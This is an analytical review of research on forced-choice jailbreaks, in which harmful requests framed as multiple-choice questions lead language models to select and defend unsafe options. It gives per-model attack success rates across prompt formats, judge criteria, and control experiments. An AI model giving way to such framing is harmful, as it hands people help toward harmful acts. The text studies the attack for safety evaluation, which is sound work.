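F5 requires reasons, and reasons count under the judge prompt, so a model that does everything F5 requires will usually meet the stricter standard as well, unless its reasons are empty or it spends most of the response warning the user. Even if nearly all the responses that give way at F5 meet that standard, they may not contain anything close to usable instructions. The 131 Chinese successes that failed the stricter test presumably include bare selections, generic filler and answers that mostly warn the user.

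The results at F7 support this second reading. F7 asks for a concrete procedure, so a measure of executable detail should differ clearly between F7 and F5. The averages that Chen and colleagues report for Chinese imply an ASR of about 32.5% and a Severe-ASR of about 31.6% at F7, so about 97% of the successes were severe. Asking for a procedure barely changed this share because it was already close to its ceiling at F5, which asks only for reasons. The counts don't show whether models volunteered procedures at F5 or gave reasons alone.

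Severe-ASR is evidence against the objection that most successes at F5 are bare letters. If they were, this stricter rate would be far below the looser one, and it isn't. Severe-ASR is much weaker evidence of how many responses would help someone carry out a harmful act. A judge would have to score reasons and procedures separately to measure that.

### Does choosing from the asker's own list do harm?

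A sceptic could accept all these counts and still doubt that they measure much harm, because the asker supplied the four options. On this view, a model that picks one behaves badly but gives the asker little help, since it reveals no new method.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) proposes scoring a response by how much specific, useful information it gives about the forbidden request, so a model's willingness to answer isn't enough for a high score. The paper found that earlier automated evaluators significantly overstated how well jailbreaks worked, partly because successful jailbreaks also tend to make a model less capable. A bare letter given in answer to a forced-choice question would presumably score close to zero.

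The reply is that a ranking can save trial and error, which one of Chen and colleagues' judge prompts names explicitly as a form of help. A harmless example shows how much it might save. A baker has four bread recipes, only one of which works at high altitude, and each attempt takes a day. If the baker tries them in random order, the expected time to a good loaf is

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 4 = 2.5 days

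An adviser who always knows the right recipe reduces that to one day. If the adviser is right with probability q, and the baker tries the remaining three at random after a wrong tip, the expected time is

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3 = 3 − 2q days

An adviser who guesses (q = 1/4) saves no time. One who is right 40% of the time cuts the wait by about seven hours, to 2.2 days. So a selection can help, but how much depends on the adviser's skill and the consequences of each failed attempt. If a failed attempt would mean getting caught, even a modest improvement could matter a good deal.

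ASR doesn't measure how well a model judges which option works best. There is no answer key for this, so a poor pick counts the same as a good one. If the four options would work about equally well, even a perfect ranking adds little.

The sceptic's case is weaker when the answer includes reasons. An explanation of why one approach works can also apply to approaches that weren't listed, and the asker may learn from it what to watch out for. Still, a reason may be wrong or only restate what is obvious from the option. The asker also may not have thought of the options, since three language models wrote 900 of the questions in this study.

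The dispute is partly about what ASR is for. Chen and colleagues say that a robustly aligned model should refuse to select any harmful option. If the aim is to find out whether refusal survives a change of format, any selection is a fair sign that it didn't, whether the model gives a bare letter or a page of reasons. But a bare letter provides very little evidence for estimating harm. Maple and colleagues score responses separately for "legitimization" (roughly, whether a response treats the harmful aim as acceptable) and "enablement" (roughly, whether it helps someone achieve that aim). They treat refusal as an intermediate signal and have explicit rules for responses that mix refusal with help. Under such a scheme, a bare letter could score badly on legitimization and still get a low score for enablement.

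The requests also vary widely in seriousness. Some concern physical violence. At the milder end, Chen and colleagues publish a redacted example about withholding a promised payment, which might be only a contract dispute. This is also their printed example of GPT-5 making an unsafe choice. ASR weights every question equally, so a model that made unsafe choices only on mild requests could score the same as one that made them on violent requests. The counts by category only partly distinguish these cases, because seriousness also varies within categories.

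Mild cases may also be the most sensitive to the judge's instructions. In Zhang's experiment, rewording the judge prompt changed the measured rate by 39.6 percentage points for copyright requests, where it is often debatable whether a response does harm. The rate changed by no more than 5.4 points in any other category. The large change occurred in one category on one benchmark, so it only suggests what might happen with disputes over payments.

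### Two formats, two ways to fail

An open-ended answer can fail only by giving harmful help in the model's own words. Once the prompt includes options, a response can also fail by choosing one. Let H stand for harmful help of the kind an open-ended answer could also give, and S for a response that selects, ranks or defends an option without giving such help. Then

ASR(F5) − ASR(F1) = [P₅(H) − P₁(H)] + P₅(S)

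where the subscripts show the format. The bracket measures how much more harmful help the model gives when the format changes. The last term has no counterpart in the open-ended test, and it would raise ASR even if the bracket were zero.

The counts limit part of that last term. At F5, 131 of 4,500 responses in Chinese (2.9%) and 188 in English (4.2%) counted towards ASR but not Severe-ASR. If the stricter judge labelled them correctly, selections without substantive reasons explain only a few percentage points of the gap. Selections with reasons are harder to classify, because some explain a harmful method well enough to belong under H and others merely compare the listed options. Bare letters should be more common at F4, which asks for a choice without reasons, so the disagreement over whether they count could matter more there.

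The change in behaviour is real. Severe-ASR rises more than tenfold from F1 to F5 in both languages, and a model that refuses an open-ended question but then defends one of four harmful answers has stopped refusing. It is uncertain how much additional harmful information the user gets. Also, all four judge prompts, as published, describe the material as a multiple-choice question with a response, which is not accurate for F1.

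In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many conclusions about the relative safety of AI systems rest on comparing attack success rates that don't measure the same thing. Another of Chen and colleagues' comparisons carries this risk. They compare their format with DAN, a role-play jailbreak, and GCG, which uses automated optimisation to find text that weakens refusal. GPT-4o judged the responses to these attacks using a separate prompt, which requires concrete steps, detailed plans or an explanation of how the harmful act works. A preference among options could never meet that requirement, so a DAN or GCG success rate isn't directly comparable with the ASR at F5.

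Maple and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by applying the same standard to each request before and after a jailbreak alters it. A standard for forced choices would also need to account for what the asker already had. In both formats, a judge could look for useful information that was not in the prompt. This would exclude the supplied options but still count a new reason or procedure.

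## How often models choose an unsafe option

Severe unsafe answers to the human-written questions are rare when the question is open-ended (F1) and common when it forces a choice (F5). In Chinese, Chen and colleagues report an average Severe-ASR of 4.7% at F1 and 53.4% at F5. The English averages are 5.0% and 51.7%. When the prompt also asks for a procedure and a better method (F7), the rates fall to 31.6% in Chinese and 44.1% in English, still roughly seven and nine times the F1 rates.

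The looser measure, ASR, follows the same pattern. In Chinese, it averages 56.3% at F5, then falls by 21.4 points at F6 and another 2.4 at F7, so nearly all of the drop comes with the first request for a procedure. The peak at F5 appears in all five harm categories.

Few of the models are close to these averages. In English, a model's highest ASR in any format ranges from 4.3% to 99.7%. The averages weight the 15 settings equally, so Qwen3-8B counts twice. A different selection of models would have given different averages.

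### The steps between F1 and F7

The first version of the paper tested the same 15 settings on 90 human-written questions, in Chinese only. Its results show where the rise happens and which models don't follow the usual pattern. The top row of this table is the average of that version's published ASR figures over all 15 settings.

| | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | F5 | F6 | F7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
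| Average | 3.9% | 12.1% | 26.5% | 43.0% | 60.4% | 40.4% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.0% | 2.2% | 3.3% | 12.2% | 11.1% | 9.5% | 11.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 18.9% | 5.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.1% | 23.3% | 34.4% | 48.9% | 47.8% | 28.9% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.1% | 18.9% | 44.4% | 77.8% | 94.4% | 92.2% | 82.2% |
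| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 13.3% | 38.9% | 34.4% | 86.7% | 14.4% | 17.8% |

About 40% of the average rise in the unsafe-choice rate from F1 to F5 occurs by F3, before the prompt includes an explicit instruction to choose. Some of the effect therefore occurs without that instruction, though the rate keeps rising once it is added.

The rate of unsafe answers peaks at F5 in 12 of the 15 settings. GPT-5 has no real peak, since it never gave more than three unsafe answers out of 90. GPT-5-mini's rate rises until F4 and then stays level. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rate peaks at F4, but only by one answer, and the model gave unsafe help on one open-ended question in nine, so it didn't refuse reliably to begin with. Claude Sonnet 4's rate hardly changes until F5, while Qwen3-4B's rises early and barely falls after its peak. At F7, Qwen3-4B still gave unsafe answers to 82% of the questions.

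Llama-3.1-8B has the most erratic results. Its dip at F4 is only four answers and may be chance, but the jump to 86.7% at F5 and the drop to 14.4% at F6 are far too large to be chance. The only addition at F6 is the request for a procedure.

Llama's collapse also appears in the revised results, which use 300 questions. In Chinese, its ASR falls from 78.0% at F5 to 6.0% at F6 and 6.3% at F7, while Qwen3-Max's falls from 65.7% to 20.3% and 12.7%. Across all 15 settings, ASR falls by an average of about 23.8 points from F5 to F7, or 357 points in total. These two drops account for about 125 of those points, a little over a third, so the average exaggerates how far most models recover.

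The fall is smaller in English, where average Severe-ASR drops by 7.6 points between F5 and F7, compared with 21.8 points in Chinese. Qwen3-Max's ASR falls in both languages, but in English it goes from 66.0% to 50.0% and then to 32.3%, which leaves it at two and a half times the Chinese rate at F7.

### Differences between families

The next table gives each setting's highest ASR in any format on the 300 human-written questions. The F1 column comes from the earlier set of 90 questions. The peaks are close to the F5 rates. In Chinese, the peaks add up to 2,573 unsafe answers, compared with 2,535 for F5 alone. In English, the totals are 2,544 and 2,515. The average F5 rate is therefore less than one point below the average peak in either language, and no setting's F5 rate can be more than 13 points below its peak.

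| Model | F1, Chinese (90 questions) | Peak, Chinese (300 questions) | Peak, English (300 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.0% ± 0.0 | 1.7% ± 1.4 | 4.3% ± 2.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.0% ± 0.0 | 19.0% ± 4.4 | 12.0% ± 3.7 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1% ± 1.7 | 31.0% ± 5.2 | 34.3% ± 5.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.3% ± 3.9 | 50.3% ± 5.7 | 44.0% ± 5.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1% ± 1.7 | 5.7% ± 2.6 | 4.7% ± 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% ± 5.0 | 39.0% ± 5.5 | 21.3% ± 4.6 |
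| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.6% ± 5.0 | 82.7% ± 4.3 | 74.7% ± 4.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.1% ± 6.1 | 43.3% ± 5.6 | 34.7% ± 5.4 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.0% ± 0.0 | 65.7% ± 5.4 | 66.0% ± 5.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 0.0% ± 0.0 | 86.7% ± 3.8 | 99.7% ± 0.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 1.1% ± 1.7 | 96.0% ± 2.2 | 98.3% ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.1% ± 1.7 | 92.3% ± 3.0 | 96.7% ± 2.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.3% ± 3.9 | 72.3% ± 5.1 | 96.7% ± 2.0 |
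| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% ± 5.6 | 78.0% ± 4.7 | 70.0% ± 5.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 16.7% ± 7.8 | 94.0% ± 2.7 | 90.7% ± 3.3 |

The margins are 95% confidence intervals from bootstrapping, which means redrawing the questions at random 10,000 times and seeing how much the rate varies. With n questions and a rate p, the result is close to the textbook formula:

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For GPT-4o mini in Chinese, that gives 1.96 × √(0.503 × 0.497/300), or 5.7 points, as in the table. The intervals cover only chance variation in which questions ended up in the set, not mistakes by the judge or the possibility that other authors would have written a different kind of question.

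A margin of zero is also misleading. Resampling 90 safe answers can only ever produce safe answers, so the bootstrap finds no variation. But a model whose true rate was 3.3% would still have about a 5% chance of giving 90 safe answers in a row:

(1 − 0.033)⁹⁰ ≈ 0.05

So 0 out of 90 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

The low F1 rates don't predict much about later rates. Qwen3-Max and GPT-5 both gave no unsafe answers at F1, but Qwen3-Max reached 65.7% in Chinese and GPT-5 only 1.7%. On the larger set, DeepSeek V3.2 went from 0.0% at F1 to 72.3% at F5 in Chinese, and GPT-4o from 1.0% to 31.0%. All four models would have looked about equally safe on an open-ended test alone.

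GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 are the clear exceptions to the general failure, choosing an unsafe option at peak rates of 4.3% and 4.7% in English. The small open models from Qwen and Mistral have the highest rates, all above 90% in English.

### Size, generation and reasoning

Within each family, the larger or more expensive model usually did better. GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o mini, Qwen3-Max did better than the small Qwen models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better than Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5-mini gave 57 unsafe answers in Chinese at its peak, compared with five for GPT-5. The gap was smaller in English, at 36 to 13.

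Model size can't fully explain these differences. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B have about the same number of parameters, but without reasoning Qwen's peak is 18 points higher than Llama's in Chinese and 28 points higher in English. Qwen3-4B has half as many parameters as Qwen3-8B, but without reasoning its rates are only slightly lower, by 11 answers in Chinese and five in English.

Newer models don't always do better. GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o, but Gemini 3 Pro Preview did no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its rate of unsafe choices is 4.3 percentage points higher in Chinese, which could be due to chance, and 13.4 points higher in English, which probably isn't.

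The sample can't separate these influences. A "mini" model differs from the larger version in training as well as size, and companies seldom publish enough detail to separate the two effects. Companies that serve models through their own software may screen requests or add hidden instructions, so a low rate might partly reflect safeguards outside the model. People who download an open model can run it without those safeguards. The Claude, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral families each have only one model in the study, so we can't tell whether a result is typical of the family or specific to that model.

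Comparing Qwen3-8B with and without reasoning is cleaner, because the model is the same. In Chinese, reasoning lowered its peak rate of unsafe answers from 96.0% to 86.7%. On the earlier 90 questions, its rate was between one and nine points lower with reasoning in all seven formats. In English the advantage disappeared. The peak was 99.7% with reasoning (299 of 300 questions) and 98.3% without, a difference of four answers. But this result comes from one small model and is weak evidence about larger ones whose developers trained them to reason about safety rules.

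### Chinese and English

The open models' peak rates are 5.5 points higher in English than in Chinese, while the proprietary models' are 4.7 points lower. Chen and colleagues point out that these differences largely cancel in the average over all 15 settings, which is 0.6 points lower in English.

The table suggests that this split between open and proprietary models is mostly a difference between DeepSeek and Gemini. DeepSeek V3.2 rose by 24.4 points in English, which is about three-quarters of the net rise among the six open settings. The other five rose by 1.7 points on average. Among the proprietary models, the three Gemini models account for about four-fifths of the net fall, and the other six fell by only 1.4 points on average.

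Grouping the models by where their developers are based fits the figures better.

| Developer's home | Settings | Higher in English | Lower in English | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China (Qwen, DeepSeek) | 5 | 5 | 0 | +8.9 |
| US or France (all others) | 10 | 2 | 8 | −5.4 |

This may be because developers do more of their safety training and testing in the language they work in. But the five Chinese settings come from only two companies. Four are from Qwen, and two of those are the same model. Many of the differences are also small. Only DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3-8B with reasoning and Gemini 2.5 Pro have confidence intervals that don't overlap between the two languages. GPT-5's rise from 1.7% to 4.3% is a difference of eight questions.

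Translation could also contribute, since a phrase that sounds mild in Chinese may sound blunt in English even when the aim is the same. The judge may also have been stricter in one language. But either would tend to shift every model's results in the same direction, so neither easily explains why the largest differences go in opposite directions.

The language difference becomes visible in the average at F7. Severe-ASR is 12.5 points higher in English, almost entirely because English rates fell much less after F5.

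### Questions written by language models

Models chose unsafe options far more often on Chinese questions written by language models than on those written by people. GPT-5's peak rate was 1.7% on the human-written questions, 12.0% on those by Gemini 2.5 Flash, 49.3% on those by Qwen3-Max and 82.7% on its own. Claude Sonnet 4's peak rates on the same four sets were 5.7%, 57.0%, 95.7% and 99.7%. On the questions by GPT-5, GPT-5-mini reached 84.0% and each of the other 12 settings reached at least 99%.

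The first version of the paper gives rates for every format on these sets. Averaged over the 15 settings, they look like this:

| Who wrote the questions | F1 | F2 | F5 | F7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (90 questions) | 3.9% | 12.1% | 60.4% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9% | 51.3% | 83.0% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 21.7% | 78.4% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5 | 17.0% | 89.5% | 97.5% | 96.8% |

The revised paper calculates its rates over all 300 questions, while the first version sometimes left a few out. Figures that appear in both versions differ by at most about 0.2 points.

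The fall after F5 almost disappears on the sets that Qwen3-Max and GPT-5 wrote. It remains for some models on the Gemini-written set, where Llama-3.1-8B drops from 94.8% at F5 to 68.6% at F7. A set also stops being useful for comparing models when nearly every answer is unsafe, because a weak model and a fairly strong one both score close to 100%.

Chen and colleagues suggest that stronger models write questions closer to the boundary of what a safety-trained model will answer, and that wording, directness and ambiguity may also contribute. A model might also find it harder to refuse questions written by a related model, but they argue that this can't be the main reason, because Claude Sonnet 4's rate still rose to 99.7% when none of the question-writing models came from Anthropic.

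The F1 column is a reason for caution, because even without options the models gave unsafe answers to the model-written questions about four to five times as often as to the 90 human-written ones. The two sets of questions must therefore differ in some way unrelated to multiple choice. The model-written questions may be vaguer, sound more respectable, or be less harmful. A safety-trained model might well write milder questions than a person would. One hint of this is that GPT-5, which was the least willing to help with the human-written questions, wrote the set with the highest F5 rates.

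A difference of 13 points at F1 could explain one of 37 points at F5, because a modest shift at F1 can go with a very large one under a forced choice. Suppose each question had a score from 0 to 10 for how alarming it looks, and a model helped with open-ended questions that scored up to 2 but gave way under a forced choice on questions that scored up to 5.

| | Score 0–2 | Score 3–5 | Score 6–10 | Unsafe when open-ended | Unsafe when forced |
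|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A (100 questions) | 5 | 20 | 75 | 5% | 25% |
| Set B (100 questions) | 15 | 80 | 5 | 15% | 95% |

The model applies the same two limits to both sets. Set B's F1 rate is only ten points higher, but its forced-choice rate is 70 points higher because most of its questions lie between the two limits. If the model-written questions are like Set B, the results on them are evidence that a forced choice moves the limit, but poor evidence of how often this would happen with seriously harmful requests.

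The F2 column gives a different reason for doubt. Showing the options without an instruction to choose raised Claude Sonnet 4's rate from 5.2% to 91.3% on the GPT-5-written set, but made no difference on the 90 human-written questions.

Scoring could explain part of this, because the judge prompts count a preference for a harmful option as unsafe. For example, a model asked how a cinema can get people to buy more popcorn than they want might offer ordinary sales advice, which a judge would probably pass. If the question also lists four pushy sales tactics as options, a model that says which one works best has preferred a harmful option, even though the harm is trivial and the model might not have refused the question without the options. A low F1 rate doesn't show that a model refused, since lawful general advice also counts as safe.

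Severe-ASR covers only the human-written questions, so it can't show whether milder harm or wording explains the gap between them and the model-written ones. One way to check would be to have people rate how serious each question is without knowing who wrote it, then compare human-written and model-written questions with similar ratings. Milder harm would be the likely explanation if the gap mostly disappeared, and wording would be a better candidate if it remained.

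Unsafe-answer rates also vary between sets of human-written questions. At F5 in Chinese, Claude Sonnet 4 gave unsafe answers to 18.9% of the first version's 90 questions but only 5.7% of the revised version's 300. Both tests used the same dated release of the model, and the difference is much too large to be sampling error. A low rate on one set may therefore not hold for another.

### Newer models and other teams

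These 14 models came out between May 2024 (GPT-4o and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3) and late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2). No other team seems to have published a replication using questions whose options are all unsafe, and there seem to be no published results on such questions for models released in 2026.

The closest thing to a replication is the paper's own revision. The average attack success rate (ASR) at F5 in Chinese was 60.4% on the original 90 questions and 56.3% on the revision's 300, and GPT-5 did best both times. But the same team ran both tests with the same kind of judge, and the question sets may overlap.

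Epifantsev and colleagues provide the nearest independent support. They put each hazardous-knowledge question to Llama-3.1-8B ten times in open-ended form and selected those it refused at least six times. Even for these questions, the model's most probable next token in multiple-choice form was almost always one of the four letters. Qwen3-8B also almost never refused in multiple choice, though it refused much less often than Llama in open-ended form. The result is not a replication, because each question had a correct answer and the models only had to give a letter. Llama's behaviour on all-unsafe options was less uniform, with 22% of its answers in Chinese still counted as safe at F5.

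The closest evidence on 2026 models is Gringras's format comparison, which included Claude Opus 4.6 but no harmful requests. The older results aren't a guide to newer models either, because OpenAI's rate fell sharply from GPT-4o to GPT-5, while Google's did not fall from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

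## Explanations tested by changing the question

Models refuse less often when a question forces a choice, but several causes could explain the rates that Chen and colleagues measured. One way to separate these causes is to change part of the question and see whether the unsafe answers disappear. Chen and colleagues ran a few such tests, mostly on GPT-4o.

### Five explanations and their predictions

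Two of the explanations are older than the research on forced choices. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed both to explain why users could still get harmful answers from safety-trained models such as GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The first, competing objectives, arises because developers train a model both to follow instructions and to avoid harm, so a prompt can set one aim against the other. The second is mismatched generalisation, which Wang and colleagues later used to explain fake alignment. *Jailbroken* lists unusual output formats as one way it can arise.

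In *Jailbroken*, Wei and colleagues supported both ideas by using them to design new prompts, which worked better than existing ones. The ideas are therefore useful for finding failures, but a prompt can succeed for reasons other than the one that inspired it. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the causes as insufficiently understood.

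Chen and colleagues adopt the idea of competing objectives and add that a forced choice changes the question from whether to answer to which option is best. These are different claims. If two objectives compete, the harm in the request counts against answering but the instruction outweighs it, whereas the harm may hardly affect the decision if the question has changed.

The options may also help by supplying harmful content that the model would not have written itself, or models may tend to pick an option when given a list.

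| Explanation | Premises | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Competing objectives | Training rewards both obedience and safety, and a forced choice makes them conflict | Unsafe answers increase as the instruction to choose gets stronger |
| Mismatched generalisation | Safety training mostly used open-ended requests, and refusal doesn't carry over to other tasks | Unfamiliar formats weaken refusal, and more open-ended safety training doesn't fix it |
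| From whether to which | A multiple-choice question calls for a comparison, which doesn't require judging the whole request | Presenting a question as multiple choice weakens refusal even without an instruction to choose |
| Options supply content | Models refuse partly because they would have to write the harmful material, and the options already contain it | Refusal returns if the options disappear or the user asks for more than they contain |
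| Habit or position | Models have learned to answer multiple-choice questions with an option, and favour some letters | Models choose even when no option makes sense, and their choices follow position more than content |

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and some results fit more than one. For example, GPT-4o's unsafe answers almost disappeared when Chen and colleagues added a refusal option. This fits competing objectives, because the model could then follow the instruction to pick a letter and still decline. It fits equally well with the idea that forced choice changes the question from whether to answer to which option to pick, because declining had become one of the options to compare.

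Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment gives some support to mismatched generalisation, because open-ended safety training did little to improve results on multiple-choice questions. But the experiment tested whether models could recognise a safe answer, and refusal may generalise differently. The explanation's premise is also hard to check, since outsiders can seldom see what a company's safety training contained.

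### Removing the reasons or the options

Chen and colleagues' main tests start from F5. Like F4, it tells the model to choose, but it also restricts the answer to the option and asks for detailed reasons at the end. The researchers removed the request for reasons in one test and the options in another. These are GPT-4o's results on the 300 human-written questions in Chinese, together with its rates in the simpler formats.

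| What the prompt contains | ASR |
|---|---|
| The question alone (F1) | 1.0% |
| The question and options (F2) | 1.3% |
| The same, labelled as multiple choice (F3) | 7.0% |
| The same, with an instruction to choose (F4) | 21.7% |
| The same, restricted to the option, with no reasons | 30.0% |
| The same, restricted to the option, then reasons (F5) | 31.0% |
| No options, but a request to answer and give reasons | 8.7% |

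Removing the reasons barely changed the attack success rate, but removing the options cut it by more than two-thirds. Chen and colleagues conclude that the availability of harmful options matters more than the pressure to explain. That seems right for GPT-4o, but the options can't be the whole cause. Given the options without any label or instruction, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to four of 300 questions, compared with three when given no options.

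Together, F1, F2, F5 and the test without options come close to a two-by-two experiment, in which the options and the request to answer each appear with and without the other. The extra effect of combining them is

(31.0 − 1.3) − (8.7 − 1.0) = 22.0 points

If the two effects had simply added up, the combined rate would have been about 9%, so GPT-4o's unsafe answers came mostly from the combination. The comparison isn't exact, because a request to answer a question differs from an instruction to choose an option, but an instruction to choose would make no sense without options.

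The combination is not necessary for every model. In English, Qwen3-8B with reasoning went from 5.0% to 55.7% when the options appeared with no instruction.

Labelling the question multiple choice also had an effect of its own, raising the average ASR across all 15 settings from 9.2% to 23.8% in Chinese and from 12.5% to 31.4% in English. The label doesn't tell the model to do anything, so this is the best behavioural evidence that the kind of task matters as well as the strength of the instruction. But "multiple choice" may imply an instruction to choose, which would fit the competing-objectives explanation, and the data don't rule this out.

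A plain request to answer and explain, with no options listed, raised GPT-4o's unsafe answers from three (1.0%) to 26 (8.7%). Neither a list of options nor a habit of choosing letters can explain that increase, so some of the effect at F5 probably has a cause other than multiple choice.

### What options add on harmless questions

Answer options can also change how well a model answers ordinary questions. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with and without options. Large models that could reason after seeing the options tended to do significantly better than they did when answering in free text. When models could reason only before seeing the options, multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-text performance.

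Part of any such gain is guessing, so Raman and colleagues subtract it. Let A be a model's accuracy without options, M its accuracy with them, and k the number of options. Their measure of exploitation is

E = (M − 1/k) − A × (k − 1)/k

A model that knows a share A of the answers and guesses the rest at random from k options would score A + (1 − A)/k, which makes E zero. With four options, a model with 60% accuracy in free text would score 70% this way. If a model with the same free-text accuracy scored 80%, E would be ten points, which means the options had helped it in some way other than by letting it guess.

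The options in a forced choice on a harmful subject could also help by giving the model something to work from. Raman and colleagues' result makes this content explanation more plausible but doesn't test it, because they measured accuracy on harmless questions. A model that can use the options to find an answer could still refuse to give it.

### Shuffling the options

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, traced position bias in 20 models mainly to token bias, meaning that a model gives some letters extra probability before taking the content of the options into account. If this bias also made letters more probable than the start of a refusal, it could contribute to models answering instead of refusing. Otherwise it would only explain which option a model picks once it has begun to answer.

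To test for position bias, Chen and colleagues shuffled the four options and compared GPT-4o's choices before and after. They kept only the questions on which both answers were unsafe. GPT-4o chose the same option, wherever it had moved to, in 66.7% of these cases. A model choosing at random would do so 25% of the time. So would a model that always picked the same letter, because a random shuffle leaves an option in its original position one time in four.

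Suppose GPT-4o chose by content in a share w of the cases, and by position or at random in the rest. Then

w + (1 − w)/4 = 0.667

and w is about 56%. On this simple model, content decided a little over half of the choices. The test can have included at most 93 questions, since GPT-4o gave only that many unsafe answers at F5, so chance alone puts a margin of at least ten points on the 66.7%. The published wording of the shuffled prompt also leaves out F5's restriction to the option, so the order may not have been the only thing that changed.

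The figure looks fairly ordinary beside results on harmless questions.

- *SCORE* (2025) reports a consistency rate of 76% for Llama-3.1 70B when answer choices change order on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.
- In *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), shuffling 20 options changed 17.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 11.0% of Gemma 4 12B's.
- *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini's choices on medical questions stayed the same only modestly more often than the 25% expected by chance.

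Most of these questions have a right answer, which should keep a model's choice consistent. A question with only unsafe options has none, so some drop in consistency would be unsurprising.

Position can also affect answers in less obvious ways than a bias toward A. In *Consider, Then Choose*, reordering only the options that Qwen3-8B had practically ruled out changed 15.3% of its answers, although every serious candidate kept its letter. However, *Look at the Text* (2024) notes that much of the research on position bias measured only the probability of the first token. The answers to F5 are written text, which may be steadier.

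Chen and colleagues also report how often the models chose each letter across all 15 settings: 27.9% for A, 18.2% for B, 24.4% for C and 29.5% for D. This rules out a strong bias shared by all the models, but an average can hide biases that differ between models. For example, the total could look fairly even if half the models preferred A and the other half preferred D.

The shuffling test shows that content influenced GPT-4o's choices, but not what criterion it used. It may have picked the option most likely to work, as the prompt asked, or the one that sounded mildest. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* similarly warns that, on ordinary tests, the wrong option a model picks is often a poor guide to the mistake it made.

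### The harmless-options control

Chen and colleagues also kept the harmful questions and the F5 format but replaced all four options with harmless, plausible alternatives. They scored the responses by Severe-ASR, the stricter measure.

| Model | Harmful options, English | Harmful options, Chinese | Harmless options, English | Harmless options, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
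| GPT-4o | 27.0% | 26.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.3% | 65.7% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59.3% | 53.3% | 2.0% | 0.3% |

The models still picked an option in most cases, so Chen and colleagues argue that a tendency to complete multiple-choice tasks can't by itself explain the loss of safety.

The argument doesn't work, because the design itself causes much of the fall. Suppose someone asks the cinema's assistant how the film ends, but the four options are now remarks from the poster, such as "It is set on an island". The assistant can choose one and defend it at length without giving away the ending. Its spoiler rate would fall to almost zero even if it obeyed every instruction to choose.

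A model that always picked an option and always gave reasons would show the largest fall, from nearly 100% to nearly zero, while still choosing in both conditions. So a pure habit of completing tasks would produce the result seen in the control.

A better reason to doubt that habit is the whole explanation is that harmful options evidently made GPT-4o less likely to choose. It usually picked an option when all four were harmless, but gave unsafe answers to only about 31% of the questions at F5 in Chinese. The small Qwen models gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of the English questions at F5, so any such difference must be small for them.

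The control rules out the possibility that the forced-choice format disabled these models' safety training so thoroughly that they volunteered harmful material whatever the options contained. They almost never did so in the control, even though the question was still harmful. This result fits the idea that the options supply the harmful content. It also fits the competing objectives explanation, since a harmless option lets a model follow the instruction and stay safe.

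A mixed list, such as one harmful option and three harmless ones, would be more informative. A model that chose only by best fit would tend to pick the harmful option, while a model whose safety training still affected its choice would tend to avoid it. Chen and colleagues leave options of varying harmfulness to future work.

Other evidence for a habit comes from Góral and colleagues, who gave four models simple sums and offered only random nouns, such as "chair" and "apple", as answers. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku consistently picked a noun, while Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2-Math-7B never did. But GPT-4o mini also rejected 80% of the unsafe or plainly wrong pairs in the researchers' household-safety test, so even a model with this habit doesn't choose regardless of danger.

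### Why Llama changes so much at F5

GPT-4o's results suggest that asking for reasons hardly matters, but Llama-3.1-8B's seem to suggest that it does. Llama's ASR rose from 16.0% at F4 to 78.0% at F5 in Chinese, and from 9.0% to 70.0% in English.

Llama may already have been choosing unsafe options at F4 but giving only a letter, which the judges didn't count. The request for reasons would then have made the same choices visible. Llama's rate fell by 6.3 points from F3 to F4 in both languages, which could have happened if the instruction to choose led the model to drop its explanations.

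But the two measures of harm make this unlikely to be the main cause. If the judges counted a selection but found no substantive content in it, it should appear in ASR but not in Severe-ASR. For Mistral-7B at F4 in English, 129 of 300 answers fit this pattern, so the judges did count bare or nearly bare choices. For Llama, one answer did in English and three in Chinese. If the judges treated the two models alike, Llama seldom gave bare choices at F4, and most of its other responses were probably refusals.

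The judges may have treated Mistral's and Llama's answers differently if Mistral repeated the option's text and Llama gave only the letter. Reading Llama's 300 responses at F4 would settle the question.

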